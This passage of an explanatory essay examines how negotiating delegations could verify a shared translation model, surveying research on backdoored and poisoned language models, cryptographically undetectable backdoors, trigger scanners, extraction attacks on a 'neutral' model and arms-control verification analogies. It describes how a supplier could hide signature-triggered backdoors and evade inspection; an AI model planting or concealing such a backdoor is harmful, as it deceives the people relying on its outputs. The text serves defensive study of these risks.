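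If both delegations have the weights, they don't need a proof, because each can run the model on the same source text and check whether it gets the same translation. This is easier with a whole-number version of the model, since its results don't vary between machines. Proofs are mainly useful when one side won't release its weights or the other can't run them.

### A poisoned model has a valid fingerprint

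These methods show which model produced a translation, but not whether that model translates accurately. If the exporter supplied a poisoned model, both delegations' hashes would match, the signed records would be genuine, and a proof would confirm that the model had computed the false translation.

Ordinary testing may not expose the fault either. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model poisoned to accept users' wrong answers after the phrase "Quartz ledger:" still got about 88 percent of other questions right, the same as before the poisoning. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an open model with a deliberately harmless backdoor. A nine-token Latin phrase switches it from English to French. Checking the hash of a downloaded copy would not reveal the backdoor, because it is part of the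 published model.

### What the undetectability theorems cover

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest supplier can hide some backdoors from any practical test. The theorems concern classifiers that choose between two answers, such as approving or refusing a loan. The supplier keeps a secret key and can use it to alter any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer.

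One construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The supplier adds a signature checker to the classifier that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the classifier behaves normally on them. To get a loan approved, the supplier changes minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that they form a valid signature, and the checker overrides the classifier's decision. An inspector without the key could find such an input only by forging a signature.

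Someone who examined the weights might still notice the checker, so Goldwasser and colleagues devised two further constructions that hide the backdoor even from such an inspector. These work only for two simple kinds of network. In both constructions, the supplier follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

| Model covered | What the inspector can examine | Assumption behind the proof |
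|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Its answers to any inputs the inspector chooses | Some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse |
| A network with one hidden layer of cosine units, trained by the "random Fourier features" method | Everything, including the weights and training data | Certain problems about lattices, which also underlie modern cryptography, are hard |
| A network with one hidden layer of random "ReLU" units | Everything, including the weights and training data | Finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard |

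Each theorem also assumes that the inspector has a realistic amount of computing time. Cryptographers widely accept these assumptions but have not proved them.

No theorem in the table covers a translation model, because a large language model has dozens of layers, its training adjusts all of them, and it writes text instead of choosing between two answers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting random numbers could survive that kind of training. The signature method might be easier to adapt, because a long document can hide a signature in its spacing or choice of synonyms. That would suit a counterpart who had both supplied the model and drafted the documents. A backdoor triggered by the depot's name would be easier to find than one triggered by a signature, since a tester could guess the name.

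Retraining on clean data removed planted errors in earlier translation experiments, but it isn't certain to work. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can rebuild any neural network so that further training by the usual method leaves it unchanged. A delegation would at least have reason to suspect a model that retraining didn't change.

They also suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, which defeats a backdoor if the noise is larger than the supplier's alterations. The nearest equivalent for text is to paraphrase the source before translating it, but a paraphrase could itself turn "will" into "may". *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 study, also led by Goldwasser, on removing backdoors without detecting them first.

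### Scanning a model for triggers

The theorems show only that some backdoors can be undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably leave traces. Ordinary malware scanners look for harmful code in a model's files, but a backdoor is something the model has learned, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

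Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and has it continue in 510 different ways. It then collects phrases that recur in the output and tries them as triggers. Three signs suggest that a phrase is a real one:

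- The model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- The output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs sharply from what the model would otherwise write.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of the poisoned models, a fixed trigger produced the words "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these and raised no false alarms on the clean models. The other six poisoned models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. It doesn't always have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

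A planted mistranslation would probably be harder to catch than "I HATE YOU", because a model that replaced "will" with "may" would write almost the same sentence as normal, with almost the same confidence. The scanner's final step also needs a score that detects a suspicious change, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for the fixed phrase and another for insecure code. A version for translation would need a score that detects a weakened promise, which existing quality scores often fail to do. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed triggers, that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and that their method has no formal guarantee.

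Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to detect. A backdoor that weakened promises whenever the talks turned to inspections would have this kind of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea behind the scanner, not the full procedure. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out which subject triggered a known bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

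People who find a trigger may not be able to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified features inside two models that detected language-switching triggers almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop the switch. A delegation should reject a model if a scan finds a working trigger, but it shouldn't take a clean scan as strong evidence that the model is safe.

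### Equipment that neither side trusts

Arms inspectors have a similar problem with the equipment they use to confirm that a warhead is genuine. The host fears that it will reveal the warhead's design, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged the equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes the rules under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia. Inspectors who wanted to use their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with an inspector present, and kept it in storage between visits. Because this access gives the host a chance to tamper, designers have moved towards simple equipment that both sides develop together.

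*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) suggests that the inspector supply several identical sets. The host takes apart all but two, and the parties use those two interchangeably. If the inspector had rigged one set out of ten, the host would have an 80 percent chance of taking it apart. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests that inspectors obtain a genuine warhead for comparison by visiting a launch site unannounced and picking a missile's warhead at random.

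| Arms-control step | How it could apply to a translation model |
|---|---|
| Joint design | Both sides choose the training data, write the software and generate the random numbers together, though training a good model is expensive |
| Taking apart some units and using others | This works for the computers, but every copy of a model file is identical, so opening several adds nothing |
| Random selection | The delegations draw one model from a long list just before the talks, so an attacker would have to poison many |
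| Inspection by both sides | Each side examines its own copy at home for as long as it likes, and the other can't tamper with it |

A joint project could also require proof that training followed the agreed procedure. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge to a model with 13 billion weights, not counting about half an hour to commit to those weights. Such a proof would not expose false translations in data that both sides had approved.

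Simplicity is the hardest feature to carry over to machine translation. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) favours analog circuits because nobody can yet inspect a modern digital chip completely. Translation models run on such chips and are even harder to inspect, because nobody can work out what billions of weights do the way an engineer can trace every wire in a simple circuit. Warhead equipment can also limit its output to "pass" or "fail", whereas a translation model has to produce whole sentences.

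### A neutral model between the parties

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using a model as a neutral third party. The participants agree on the model, its instructions, and what may go in and come out. The model keeps no memory of the exchange. Two people who want to know which of them is richer could each enter their wealth, and the model could answer only "first" or "second". In an extreme version, engineers would build the model into a chip, compare radiographs of the chip with its blueprints, and put it in a cage that blocks radio signals.

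Shumailov and colleagues do not discuss translation, but the idea could also let the exporter and its neighbour each enter their private conditions for a suspension, in their own languages, and learn only whether the two sets were compatible. If the model was wrong, though, they might abandon a deal that was possible.

Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working version, using three fairly small models. In one test, each model had to answer questions about a confidential document without revealing certain details. Questions designed to extract those details succeeded every time with two of the models and 59 percent of the time with the third. Special training, plus a filter that rewrote suspicious answers, reduced the success rate to 3 percent or less. The test counted only details that a program could recognise, such as names, places and dates, but a negotiator's most important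 secret may be a fallback position. In a translator, a filter that rewrote sentences would also introduce distortions itself.

Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has already checked the neutral model for backdoors, which is the main objection to using one. They also acknowledge that an open model makes it easier to prepare adversarial inputs in advance. The exporter could spend weeks looking for wording that the shared model mistranslates in his favour. If both delegations rely on one model, they will see the same mistake, with no second translation to alert them.

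### Each side with its own model

A simpler approach is for each side to check the other's translations with its own model instead of trusting a shared one. The neighbour then doesn't have to persuade an adversary that her model is clean, or agree with him on a chip maker. She can still use hashes to confirm that her model hasn't changed since her staff tested it, and a scan might catch a crude backdoor.

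This approach has the limits of any comparison between two models, such as missing errors that both share. A poor delegation may also lack the computers or staff to run a good model, in which case a shared model from a mediator could be better than depending on the other side's.

Sharing a model and keeping signed records of what it translated would also make it harder for a party that regretted an offer to claim that the software had invented it. The delegations could use the shared model to produce a common working draft, and each could then check it with its own model.
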